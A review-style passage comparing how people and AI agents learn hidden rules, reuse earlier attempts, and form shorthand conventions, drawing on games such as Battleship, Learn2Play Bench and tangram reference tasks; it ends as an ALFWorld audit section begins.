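Even so, the comparison between people and agents is uneven. The agents had played millions of practice games but had seen only boards. People hadn't practiced, but they had seen crosses, rectangles and mirror images all their lives, and they knew from the instructions that they would be uncovering patterns. The results therefore support the claim that people bring useful expectations about shapes to the game, but don't show that people would be better than the agents at discovering an unfamiliar rule from the boards alone.

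### Agents that also learn from descriptions

If people's advantage comes from their expectations, it should be possible to give an agent some of them. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tried this on 4 × 4 boards. They had people generate the boards rather than choosing rules themselves. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and decided what colour it should be if a "very simple rule" had produced the board. The next participant received the result with a different tile covered. The 500 most frequent boards became the human-made set, and a network again produced matched boards.

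An agent trained only on human-made boards still did better on the matched boards. Its training should have given it an advantage on the human-made boards, so this result strengthens the suspicion that matched boards are easier for this kind of network.

The researchers then trained the agents to play while also predicting a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board. Some descriptions came from people, who might write that the red tiles form a U. Others were automatically generated lists of the row and column of every red tile. A third kind was a short program that drew the board. In one version, the software could save useful pieces of code and reuse them, so a U needed only one command.

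| What the agent also learned to predict | Its score on human-made boards, compared with matched boards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Worse |
| The hidden board itself | No significant difference |
| Automatic lists of red tiles | Worse |
| People's descriptions | Better |
| Programs without reusable pieces | No significant difference |
| Programs with reusable pieces | Better |

Predicting people's descriptions improved the agent's performance on the human-made boards and worsened it on the matched ones, which people also struggle with. This effect seems to have come from abstraction, meaning the use of a short name for a whole shape, because language that only listed the tiles did not produce it. The boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when the programs could reuse pieces.

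Every agent in the table used the same kind of network, so a preference for matched boards depends at least partly on what a network learns from. Language models train on an enormous number of human descriptions, including those of shapes and games, so they may not play like the agents with no extra task.

### Language models playing Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested language models on a similar hidden board. In their version of Battleship, one player, the captain, has to find the ships on an 8 × 8 board. Each turn, the captain fires at a tile or asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a ship in the top row. A second player, the spotter, sees the whole board and answers. The captain has at most 40 shots and 15 questions. The researchers recorded 126 games between pairs of people, with 42 participants and 18 boards. Each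 model then played 54 games as captain, three on each board, with GPT-5 as the spotter.

The main score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the captain finds most of the ships with few wasted shots. For example, on a board with 14 ship tiles, a captain who sinks every ship scores 0.72 if it takes 25 shots and 0.52 if it takes 40. The small model Llama-4-Scout averaged 0.37, GPT-4o averaged 0.45, and GPT-5 averaged 0.72, which is about as well as people did.

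The weaker models asked more questions than people did but gained less from them. They asked 14 or 15 per game, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight. Llama-4-Scout could have worked out the answers to 18.5% of its questions from the information it already had. A captain can waste few questions, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and at most 0.53 bits if one answer in ten is wrong, as the researchers assumed.

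Grand and colleagues also gave the models a helper program that generated many possible boards consistent with the shots and answers so far. The program used these boards to pick the most informative of several questions the model had suggested, to fire at the tile most likely to contain a ship, and to decide when to stop asking questions. With this help, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, and both usually beat people and GPT-5 on the same boards. Better questions alone added less than 0.03, which suggests that the weaker models' main difficulty was turning answers into good shots. GPT-5 did not gain significantly from help with its questions or shots, so it may already have been doing something equally effective.

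The same approach worked in *Guess Who?*, a game in which players identify a hidden character by asking about features such as age and hair. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%. In both games, the helper has an advantage because someone had already built a regularity of the game into it. The Battleship helper, for instance, has code for how ships can lie on a board and applies it at every turn, whereas a language model may have learned the same rule and still fail to use it.

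However, the Battleship scores don't show which regularity GPT-5 uses, because every board followed the rules of the game. GPT-5 might reason about where a whole ship could fit, or it might rely largely on a cruder habit, such as firing next to any hit, or on Battleship advice from its training text. Boards where the ship tiles form irregular clumps, with the same number of tiles and neighbouring pairs as before, could help to separate these explanations. On those boards, the score of a captain who extends straight lines would drop more than that of one who fires next to every hit.

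### Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices

One language model, Centaur, has learned from people's moves in the tile-revealing task. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, converted the records of 160 psychology experiments into text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict each participant's next choice. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model for comparison.

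*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, reports an average prediction error on the tile-revealing task of 1.87 for the Centaur model and 2.74 for the original Llama. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so these averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 15% and 6%. Centaur is therefore much better at predicting where people click, but this doesn't mean that it plays well or has learned the rules. The preprint doesn't compare Centaur with a psychological model on this task, and it gives each model a single figure for all boards. Separate errors for rule-made and matched boards would show whether Centaur's predictions are better where people can use a rule.

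Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs information about the task to predict people's choices. They used the four tasks on which it had predicted people best, which did not include the tile-revealing task. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each turn. In another, they replaced the instructions with an instruction to always output the letter J. In the most severe condition, they kept only the participant's key presses.

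Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false. When it was given only the key presses, it did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

The strength of the evidence for this conclusion varies between conditions. Deleting the instructions leaves a lot of information in place. In a task about planting trees, for example, the record still includes a description of each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points the other choice would have earned. A reader could work out most of the task from that. The instruction to output J is also a questionable test, because Centaur is designed to predict what a participant will do. If a participant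 has pressed other keys as well, a good model should predict that this will continue, regardless of the instructions.

The result with only the key presses is harder to explain away, because it shows that in some tasks the order of a person's choices is enough to beat a model designed for them. This may be partly because the specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could pick up each person's habits as the record went on. But Centaur always did best with the full original text, so it does use information about the task when it has it. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, though he also thought Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

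Xie and Zhu also ran the opposite test. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, they report that Centaur beats the specialised models even when no task is present, but does worse than them in other tasks when the history of choices is removed. Together, these results make a stronger case than deleting the instructions alone, because they show that Centaur's advantage depends heavily on the history.

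Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur on unfamiliar material, and it still predicted people's choices well when a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships in an otherwise similar decision task. That rules out recall of the spaceship story, but people probably repeat and switch choices similarly whatever the story, so a model that relied on those habits could also predict their choices. A better test would keep the task and instructions the same but use participants whose choices follow a different order, for example because the rewards favour switching over repeating.

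## Experiments in which language models play the same game again

Battleship tests how well a model uses rules it already knows. Researchers test whether a model can learn a pattern from experience by having it play an unfamiliar game several times and checking whether its score rises. As with the bowl that was always in cabinet 4, a rising score has at least three possible explanations: the model may have repeated actions that worked before, learned which choices succeed most often, or inferred the rule.

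Poisoner, a game in Learn2Play Bench, shows how these differ. At each of three banquets, the player serves a king one of eight dishes, which he accepts or rejects. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, he accepts only dishes that are spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. If the menus never changed, an agent could get full marks by choosing the menu positions that had worked before. This no longer works when the menus change. An agent that has noticed that the king likes meat will still do better than chance, but every menu also contains at least one dish that meets four of the five conditions, and only an agent that knows all five can reliably avoid it.

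### Repeating the instance or only the rule

An agent plays each game in Learn2Play Bench for five episodes, or ten if the game is hard, and starts afresh in each of three trials. Li and colleagues scale the scores so that 100 is a reference score, usually the best possible. They then average the three trials and fit a straight line to the results:

score in episode t ≈ a + b × t

The learning slope is b, the number of points gained per episode.

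The researchers ran eleven models in OpenCode, a program that lets a model use files and run code while it plays. All of them improved, with slopes ranging from 1.83 for GPT-5 Mini to 6.30 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slope of 5.22, and GPT-6 Astra had 5.88. Kimi K3 barely improved when the researchers wiped its record after each episode, so the games don't just get easier in later episodes.

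As a control for the ten games that normally change between episodes, agents also played the first instance of each ten times in a row. An agent that only replays its actions should improve in the control but not in the changing version.

| Learning slope over ten episodes | Same instance | Changing instances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
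| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (nine games) | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

The first seven agents ran in OpenCode. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost about half their slope when the instances changed, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to the instance. Opus 5 lost only a seventh, and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly better with changing instances. Every agent still had a positive slope when the instances changed, which replaying actions can't easily explain.

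With only three trials per game, the smaller differences could be noise. In the main experiment, slopes in the changing games had a trial-to-trial standard deviation of about 1.1 for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and 1.9 for Qwen. If the control is equally noisy, the standard error of the difference between the two columns is about 0.9 for the Claude models and 1.6 for Qwen. Sonnet's drop of 2.67 is then about three times its standard error, while the changes for Opus and Qwen are well below one standard error. These estimates probably overstate the noise somewhat, because most games in the main experiment had only five episodes.

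The slope is also a poor measure of how quickly an agent learns. An agent that scores 0 in its first episode and 100 in the other nine has a slope of 5.45. One that starts at 0 and gains ten points per episode, ending at 90, has a slope of 10, although it improved far more slowly. GPT-5.6 Sol's low slope in Codex on the repeated instance could mean that it learned little or that it did well from the start. And since the slope is based only on scores, an agent that gets the same score with half as many actions has a slope of zero. ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar games, measures this kind of improvement.

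The program around the model seems to matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol lost half of its slope in OpenCode but none in Codex, which is made by the model's developer. A benchmark that tests a model in only one such program may therefore be measuring the combination of model and program.

### Positions, preferences and clues

The game records show more directly what some agents had learned. In one trial of Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in episodes 2, 3 and 5, even though the menu had changed each time and the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. The agent had recorded this policy in its saved notes. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes instead. It worked out that sourness didn't matter, ruled out temperature after the king accepted a dish that wasn't hot, and went on to test saltiness. Opus 5 eventually inferred all five conditions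 in one trial and repeatedly scored 100 on new menus.

In another game, SynergyCorp, the player has to please a series of bosses, and the objects on each boss's desk are clues to what that boss likes. Li and colleagues compared three models in the tenth episode, giving each the same bosses and 30 actions. Opus 5 had learned what the objects meant, so it often picked an effective action immediately and scored 137. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action per boss as a test and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences by trial and error and scored 67. Learning the rule saved actions, but this affected the score only because the number of actions was limited.

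The researchers chose these single runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common each behaviour is. Li and colleagues did look for evidence that agents had discovered each game's rules, but they don't give an overall percentage because their standard varied between games. For some games an agent had to show that it knew the whole rule, while for others successful play could count.

### What the agent carries from one episode to the next

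An agent that reads its old games word for word may copy them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that look up similar past tasks before starting a new one. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so this alone doesn't prove copying. The effect of storing wrong answers is better evidence. An agent that answers questions about medical records got 39% right when it stored only its correct answers, but 13% when it stored all its answers. With a fixed set of 100 examples, it got 17%. These experiments mostly used GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than today's models.

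Written lessons could avoid this by keeping the rule and dropping the details. Li and colleagues tested several kinds of record with three models. The slopes below are for all twenty games.

| Record available in the next episode | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | −1.08 | 0.36 |
| Full history of earlier episodes | 4.69 | 2.87 | 1.56 |
| Short lessons written after each episode | 3.35 | 2.93 | 0.97 |
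| Step-by-step workflows from successful episodes | 0.62 | 0.43 | −0.98 |

The workflows, which are closest to a recipe for replaying actions, hardly helped. Full histories did best with Kimi K3, but the trials varied enough that their advantage over short lessons could be chance. Full histories also did not tie the agent more closely to one instance. With full histories, Opus 5's slope fell from 3.76 in the same-instance control to 2.88 with changing instances, and with short lessons it fell from 3.33 to 2.70. However, full histories required Kimi K3 to read more than three times as much text per episode as short lessons did.

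An agent can learn the wrong lesson when it generalises too soon. In GemForge, a game about combining gems, one agent tried fusing jade with opal and got slag. Its updated instructions then prohibited any fusion at that level or the next, including combinations it had never tried. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured a similar mistake in a controlled setting. A model read about an earlier run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model was given the lesson and both tools' long-run success rates, and chose a tool for the next run. Across eleven models, the fresh sessions chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that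 failures were independent. It also varied a lot between models, and was small or absent in the Claude and GPT models.

The lessons a model writes for itself can get worse as it keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, used 19 puzzles about coloured grids, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without help. They showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles when it used those lessons. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. In a longer test, agents managed their own notes while working through a stream of puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 78% without notes, and with notes it peaked at 80% before falling to 68%. Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58%, then fell to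 48%, which was still better than without notes.

*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reports that raw records help less as they get longer, or as the details of the new task differ more from those of the old one. It recommends storing the full record but giving the agent a short account of the procedure, adapted to the new task, with a list of what the agent needs to check again. That seems sensible, since it keeps the evidence for a rule without encouraging the agent to copy old details.

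### Settling too early

An agent can also stop improving because it has found a plan that works. In one GemForge trial, Opus 5 concluded after a failed fusion that it had found every useful recipe. It then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible.

Li and colleagues think people are less prone to this. For each game, they recruited 21 to 30 college students, who played without AI tools or code. The best student in each game peaked at 84.3 on average, slightly above the best agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code, at 81.8. But this compares the best of more than twenty people with an agent's average over three trials. The average student peaked at 43.6, below every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode, and had a slope of 2.72.

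The top three students in each repeated game varied their play more than agents using Opus 5 did. The similarity between action sequences in consecutive episodes, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the agents. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39, and the agents 52 times out of 238. However, some of those agents had no record of earlier episodes and couldn't have detected that they were repeating themselves.

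JafariRaviz and colleagues designed tasks in which settling on an option early tends to give lower rewards. Besides the hidden curve with one narrow peak, they used a tree of hidden rewards. Some branches start with high rewards that barely improve, while others start with low rewards and end with the highest ones. With 48 queries, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning found a reward averaging 63% of the maximum, and a simple script that chose partly at random averaged 96%.

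Their third task has 15 true-or-false settings and 120 hidden conditions, and the agent learns only how many conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four particular settings to all be right. A random guess meets it one time in sixteen, and getting three of the four right gives no hint. The script spends its first 24 queries on random guesses, which gives it a 79% chance of meeting the condition, and only then makes small changes to its best guess. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made small changes from the beginning and reached 45% of the maximum, compared with 78% for GPT-5 and 84% for the script.

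When JafariRaviz and colleagues split GPT-5's 48 queries on the tree into four runs of 12, with no memory carried between runs, and kept the best result, its score rose from 63% to 94%. Splitting the queries can't help an agent that already searches as well as possible, because it could make the same queries in one long run. It helped GPT-5 because each new run gave the model another chance to start on a good branch.

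Replacing the history with periodic summaries also raised Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 62% on the hidden curve. This doesn't contradict the findings about faulty lessons, because the summaries kept all the evidence. They listed every point the model had tried, in order, and highlighted the gaps between them, which left the model less planning to do.

### Inferring a rule from other players' games

*Hero's Journey*, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), separates discovering a rule from exploring. The agent reads records of earlier adventurers who defeated guardians, and then has to defeat a new one. A hidden rule determines what the agent needs, based on the guardian's class and role. In four of the eight tasks, the rule determines which weapon to buy, and in the other four it determines extra steps, such as drinking a potion before or after buying the weapon. The records always contain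 enough information to work out the rule, but four of them are misleading and follow no pattern.

The agent has just enough actions to try every option. If there are five possible weapons and each attempt takes four actions, it gets 20. An agent that knows the rule needs only one attempt. For each success, the efficiency is

(n / t − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and t is the attempt that succeeded. With five weapons, success at the first attempt scores 1, at the second 0.375 and at the fifth 0. The final score is this efficiency multiplied by the success rate.

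Zheng and colleagues treat 0 as the score for brute-force search, but such a search scores 0 only if it tries the right option last. An agent that tries the options in random order will sometimes find the right one sooner. The average of n / t over all positions is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.28 for five options, so this agent scores (2.28 − 1) / 4 = 0.32 on average. The table compares this figure with the results of the two strongest models and seven people.

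| What the hidden rule does | Options | Random order | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon size is a sum over class and role | 5 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Class sets weapon size, role sets colour | 9 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Class decides whether role sets size or colour | 6 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Class sets weapon size, but one role overrides it | 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
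| Number of extra steps is a sum over class and role | 3 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Class sets the extra step, role sets its place | 4 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Class decides whether role sets the step or its place | 3 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Class sets the step and its place, but one role overrides both | 4 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

On three of the weapon tasks, both models did far better than trial and error, which suggests that they had inferred at least part of the rule. On the remaining one, they did little better than random order, and GPT-5.4-mini could not state the rule at all. Zheng and colleagues also varied how many records the models saw. On that last task, scores rose and then fell as the records came closer to revealing the whole rule. The models were probably copying weapons from the records, since the scores of an agent that picked from those weapons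 at random would follow much the same pattern.

Where the rule determined extra steps, the models often did worse than a baseline that makes attempts in random order. This baseline assumes that the agent carries out every attempt correctly and never repeats one, so the models' low scores may partly reflect trouble carrying out actions rather than finding the rule. The models could also write at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, which left little room to work out a rule. Larger current models with more room to reason might do much better.

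### Training a model to use its earlier attempts

Ordinary training rewards a model for succeeding at one attempt, which does little to encourage using that attempt to gather information for the next. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward with a method called ORBIT. A model plays the same instance of a game three times with its full history in view, and its reward is the number of successes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle. They then tested it on two games it had not trained on: navigating a maze, and Mastermind, in which the player has to guess a hidden sequence.

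| Success rate in the third episode | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single episodes of the same five games | 45% | 21% |
| Trained with ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

A larger model trained in the same way, Qwen3-14B, matched GPT-5.2 on these two games. Part of the improvement in the maze came from trying new routes. After failing in the first episode, the original model reached an average of 1.6 new places in the second, and the ORBIT model reached 4.7. But the model trained on single episodes reached 4.1, so exploration alone doesn't explain ORBIT's advantage. The benefit of using earlier results is clearer in Mastermind, where the player gets only three guesses per episode but has feedback from up to six earlier guesses by the third episode.

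ORBIT therefore seems to teach a general habit of using earlier attempts that carries over to new games. But what the model learns within a test game may still be specific to that instance. Once it has found the way out of a maze, its best strategy is to replay the same moves, and the reward encourages this. A fourth episode, in a new maze built on the same principle, would show whether it had learned more than the route.

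## Experiments on whether conversations between partners get shorter

Two partners who see the same item repeatedly can save effort by agreeing on a name for it, which a single player can't do. Psychologists study this with the repeated reference game, in which one player, the director, describes an item and the other, the matcher, picks it out of a set. The items are usually tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, because these have no standard names. After going through the whole set, the players repeat it.

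In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people describe and identify the same ten tangrams five times. The average description shrank from 20 words to 6, while accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. The director has to say a lot at first because they don't yet know how the matcher sees the figure. Suppose the matcher picks correctly after hearing about a leaping dancer with a diamond-shaped head and one raised arm. Both players now have evidence that they see the figure the same way, so next time "the dancer" is enough. Psychologists call this kind of agreement a conceptual pact.

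Practice alone might also make people quicker. To check this, *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) compared recurring tangrams with control tangrams in games played by 151 pairs. Matchers became faster during the experiment, but their speed improved significantly more on the recurring tangrams.

### Short names for recurring towers

*Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) studied a task with several steps. In each trial, one partner saw a picture of two block towers and typed instructions. The other, who couldn't see the picture or reply, placed the blocks. There were only three different towers, each made of four blocks, so each of the 49 pairs of partners had to build every tower eight times over twelve trials.

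The instructors began by describing individual blocks and later used names such as "C shape". *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same experiment, references to single blocks fell from 7.3 per trial in the first repetition to 3.6 in the fourth, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Each tower has four blocks, so the final figures add up to eight blocks, the number in a scene. On average, instructors named about one tower and described the other block by block. The initial figures add up to 9.7 blocks, more than a scene contains, probably because some instructors described the blocks and then named the tower they formed.

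Maeda and colleagues also had 20 pairs build LEGO towers using speech and gestures. Names tended to come near the end of the first instructions and near the start of later ones. In the first repetition, 19 of the 20 builders placed the blocks on the grid one at a time, but in the last, 11 put the whole tower together before placing it. The names therefore seem to have stood for a unit of action as well as saving words.

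McCarthy and colleagues explain the shift with a model that writes each scene as a short program. It starts with basic commands, such as placing a horizontal block or moving left. After each trial, it can add a fragment of a program to its library as a new command. It scores a library as

score = −w × (number of commands in the library) − (total length of the shortest programs for the scenes so far)

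so a fragment is worth adding once it has saved more than w commands. Suppose a tower takes six commands without its own fragment and one with it. Each appearance then saves five, and with w = 9.6, the fragment pays for itself the second time the tower appears.

Knowing a fragment doesn't oblige the instructor to name it, because the builder might not understand the name. The model therefore chooses between programs by weighing clarity against length:

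utility = (1 − β) × Σ ln P(the builder takes the intended step) − β × (length of the program)

With β = 0, the simulated instructor keeps describing single blocks even when it has a fragment for the whole tower. With β above 0.5, it drops nearly all block-level instructions by the third repetition, and the builder makes more mistakes. A value of 0.3 matches people best. The model is less convincing as an account of how people learn, because it always finds pieces of towers before whole towers, and people rarely named such pieces.

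### Pairs of models that start at two turns

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. The human games came from an existing collection of spoken conversations. Both partners saw a board of 20 tangram pieces, and one described the target piece to the other. A correct guess earned a point and the partners swapped roles, while a wrong guess lost two points and the round continued. The agents couldn't click on a piece, so they selected it by a two-letter tag, which they were not allowed to mention in conversation. They had the full history of messages and pictures. Neither the agents nor the people were told to be brief.

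| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.79% | 95.03% |
| Turns per correct guess, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Turns per correct guess, whole session | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Words in the first description of a piece | 28.97 | 71.70 |
| Words in the second description of the same piece | 15.26 | 69.09 |

The agents averaged a steady 2.03 turns, or messages, per round. We can't tell from this average whether they learned anything, because it was already almost as low as possible. A guesser had to write "I know the answer!" before naming a piece, so every successful round took at least two turns. People had no such minimum, and in 31% of their rounds the guesser picked a piece without a recorded word. Their whole-session average also includes the slow first 20 rounds. If every round counts equally, they averaged about 2.1 turns in the later rounds, roughly the same as the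 agents at the start.

People used 47% fewer words the second time they described a piece, and the agents used 4% fewer. The agents had room to shorten their descriptions, since they averaged about 129 words per round over whole sessions, while people averaged about 21. The first and second descriptions make the fairest comparison because the agents' sessions averaged only 20 rounds, compared with 78 for people, so the agents had fewer chances to shorten a description further.

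The agents' sessions were short because each ended when an agent leaked a tag. There were 45 sessions and 45 failed rounds, so the lower success rate probably reflects broken rules more than misidentified pieces. Failures rose from 3.7% of the first 20 rounds to 8.2% of later ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the agents didn't benefit from their shared history, but the agents may have become worse at following the rule.

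### Speakers who never met

Two people describing the same shape will share some words even if neither has learned from the other. To measure this overlap, Wang and colleagues created artificial conversations by combining a round from one pair with a round from another pair. The two rounds were about the same shape, came from a similar point in the session and, where possible, had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Both speakers had played the game, but not with each other. If partners agree on their own names for the shapes, real pairs should share more wording than these re-paired speakers.

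In real conversations between people, about one turn in five contained an expression that both partners used, while the re-paired conversations rarely contained any. For the agents, about 98% of turns contained a shared expression, in both real and re-paired conversations. Agents from different conversations described the pieces in much the same words, presumably because they were copies of one model.

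This result has a similar weakness to the turn count. An agent's turn averaged about 59 words and a person's about 7, so nearly every agent turn would contain some shared expression. Agents could have developed a few names of their own without changing the figure. The gap for people may also be too large, because the re-paired conversations averaged fewer than 10 rounds, giving expressions less chance to recur. Cutting the real conversations to the same length would make the comparison fairer. The fall in description length is better evidence that people formed pacts and the agents mostly didn't.

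### Getting models to say less

Models can learn from a shared history without using fewer words. In Jones and colleagues' tangram game, pairs of GPT-5 agents began with 58-word descriptions and 56% accuracy. By the fourth time through the set, their accuracy was 99%, but they still used 56 words per description at the end. Feedback after each guess evidently helped them settle on descriptions that worked.

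Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found instead that accuracy fell from 92% to 77% as pairs of GPT-5.2 agents matched pictures of baskets over four rounds. The agents could reread the old messages but not see the earlier pictures. When some of the same researchers repeated the task with those pictures included, accuracy stayed high, so the missing pictures may explain much of the decline.

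The second experiment, in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), also compared two kinds of instruction. Agents prompted to be informative but concise stayed wordy, and GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710 words per round. With a prompt to shorten descriptions from round to round, GPT-5.5's descriptions of all twelve baskets shrank from a total of 59 words to 33, with 97.5% accuracy in the last round. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the output format, so the instruction to shorten descriptions may not account for the whole difference.

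One likely reason models don't shorten their messages unprompted is that they aren't penalized for length, as in McCarthy's model when β is 0. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested this by changing what a small model, Gemma-3-12B, was rewarded for. In simulated games, the model wrote four descriptions of each picture, and a second model guessed the picture from each. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the shortest description that had led to a correct guess. In new games with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter as the pictures recurred, and its partners guessed correctly more often. A version trained only for success made its messages 7% longer over a game. When another version was trained only for brevity, a simulated listener guessed at close to chance. Training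 on natural human conversations can help too, according to *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025).

However, short messages don't guarantee that the partners understand each other. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write like a person, using brief comparisons that got shorter as the game went on. Its conversations with people then became as short as those between two people, but they were still significantly less accurate.

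### Reusable parts without a partner

If people name towers because they think of them as units, they should also build reusable units when working alone. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build a series of grid patterns from basic shapes and operations such as mirroring. Participants could save any intermediate result to reuse in later patterns, and nearly all did. They averaged 3.9 steps per pattern in one experiment and 4.5 in the other, compared with 8.6 and 9.6 for programs that used only the basic shapes. Their solutions stayed about the same length as the patterns became more complex.

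A system based on GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, built smaller libraries for the same puzzles. The researchers measured how much each library would shorten the solutions to the whole series, including puzzles still to come. People's most common helpers shortened them more than GPT-5.2's did in both experiments. In the second, where groups of four patterns shared a hidden part, people's helpers also beat an algorithm that chose whatever best shortened past solutions. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers with future puzzles in mind. That is plausible, but pooling the choices of 30 people filters out individual mistakes, and the researchers didn't compare people with a model that predicts future puzzles.

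A library can grow without its contents being reused. LEGO-Prover is a system in which a language model turns written proofs into computer-checkable ones and stores lemmas, small proved results, for later. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined 189 successful proofs that the system produced with GPT-4o-mini. Thirteen contained a stored lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. The paper also found no lemma repeated this way with GPT-4o or o3-mini. With those two models, LEGO-Prover solved more problems than a simpler method given the same number of attempts, but each attempt used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computing. When both methods used the same amount of computing, the advantage disappeared. All three models are much weaker than today's, so newer ones may reuse more.

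People don't always reuse the names they create, either. In *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang, 2020), users taught a simulated household robot new commands by breaking them into steps it already knew. On a task that took at least 12 basic commands, three users eventually needed only about one instruction for every five actions. But across all tasks, some of which took only four commands, users mostly went back to basic commands. For a short task, spelling out the steps may have been easier than teaching a name and trusting the robot to understand it.

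### Two ways to finish in two turns

A two-turn conversation can come from a name the partners have agreed on or from a first description so full that the matcher has nothing to ask. Replacing the matcher halfway through a game would help distinguish the two cases. A new matcher wouldn't know what "the dancer" refers to, so a pair that relied on the name would need more words or turns again, while a pair that relied on full descriptions would continue as before. Long conversations need a similar check, because the GPT-5 pairs in the tangram game improved greatly while their descriptions stayed almost the same length. Their accuracy with a new partner would show how much of that improvement depended on the shared history.

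## An audit of ALFWorld, a household benchmark that a fixed search order solves

When an agent wins a game in ALFWorld, a household benchmark, in ten steps, its success is as hard to interpret as a two-turn conversation. In November 2026, Chen and Chen tested how little of each game an agent has to read to win.

### The games and the list of permitted actions

ALFWorld games take place in 120 simulated rooms: 30 kitchens, 30 bedrooms, 30 bathrooms and 30 living rooms. There are six types of task. In the simplest, the agent finds an object and puts it somewhere. In three others, it has to clean, heat or cool the object first. In the last two, it examines an object under a lamp or puts away two objects of the same kind. If a command fails or changes nothing, the game prints "Nothing happens."

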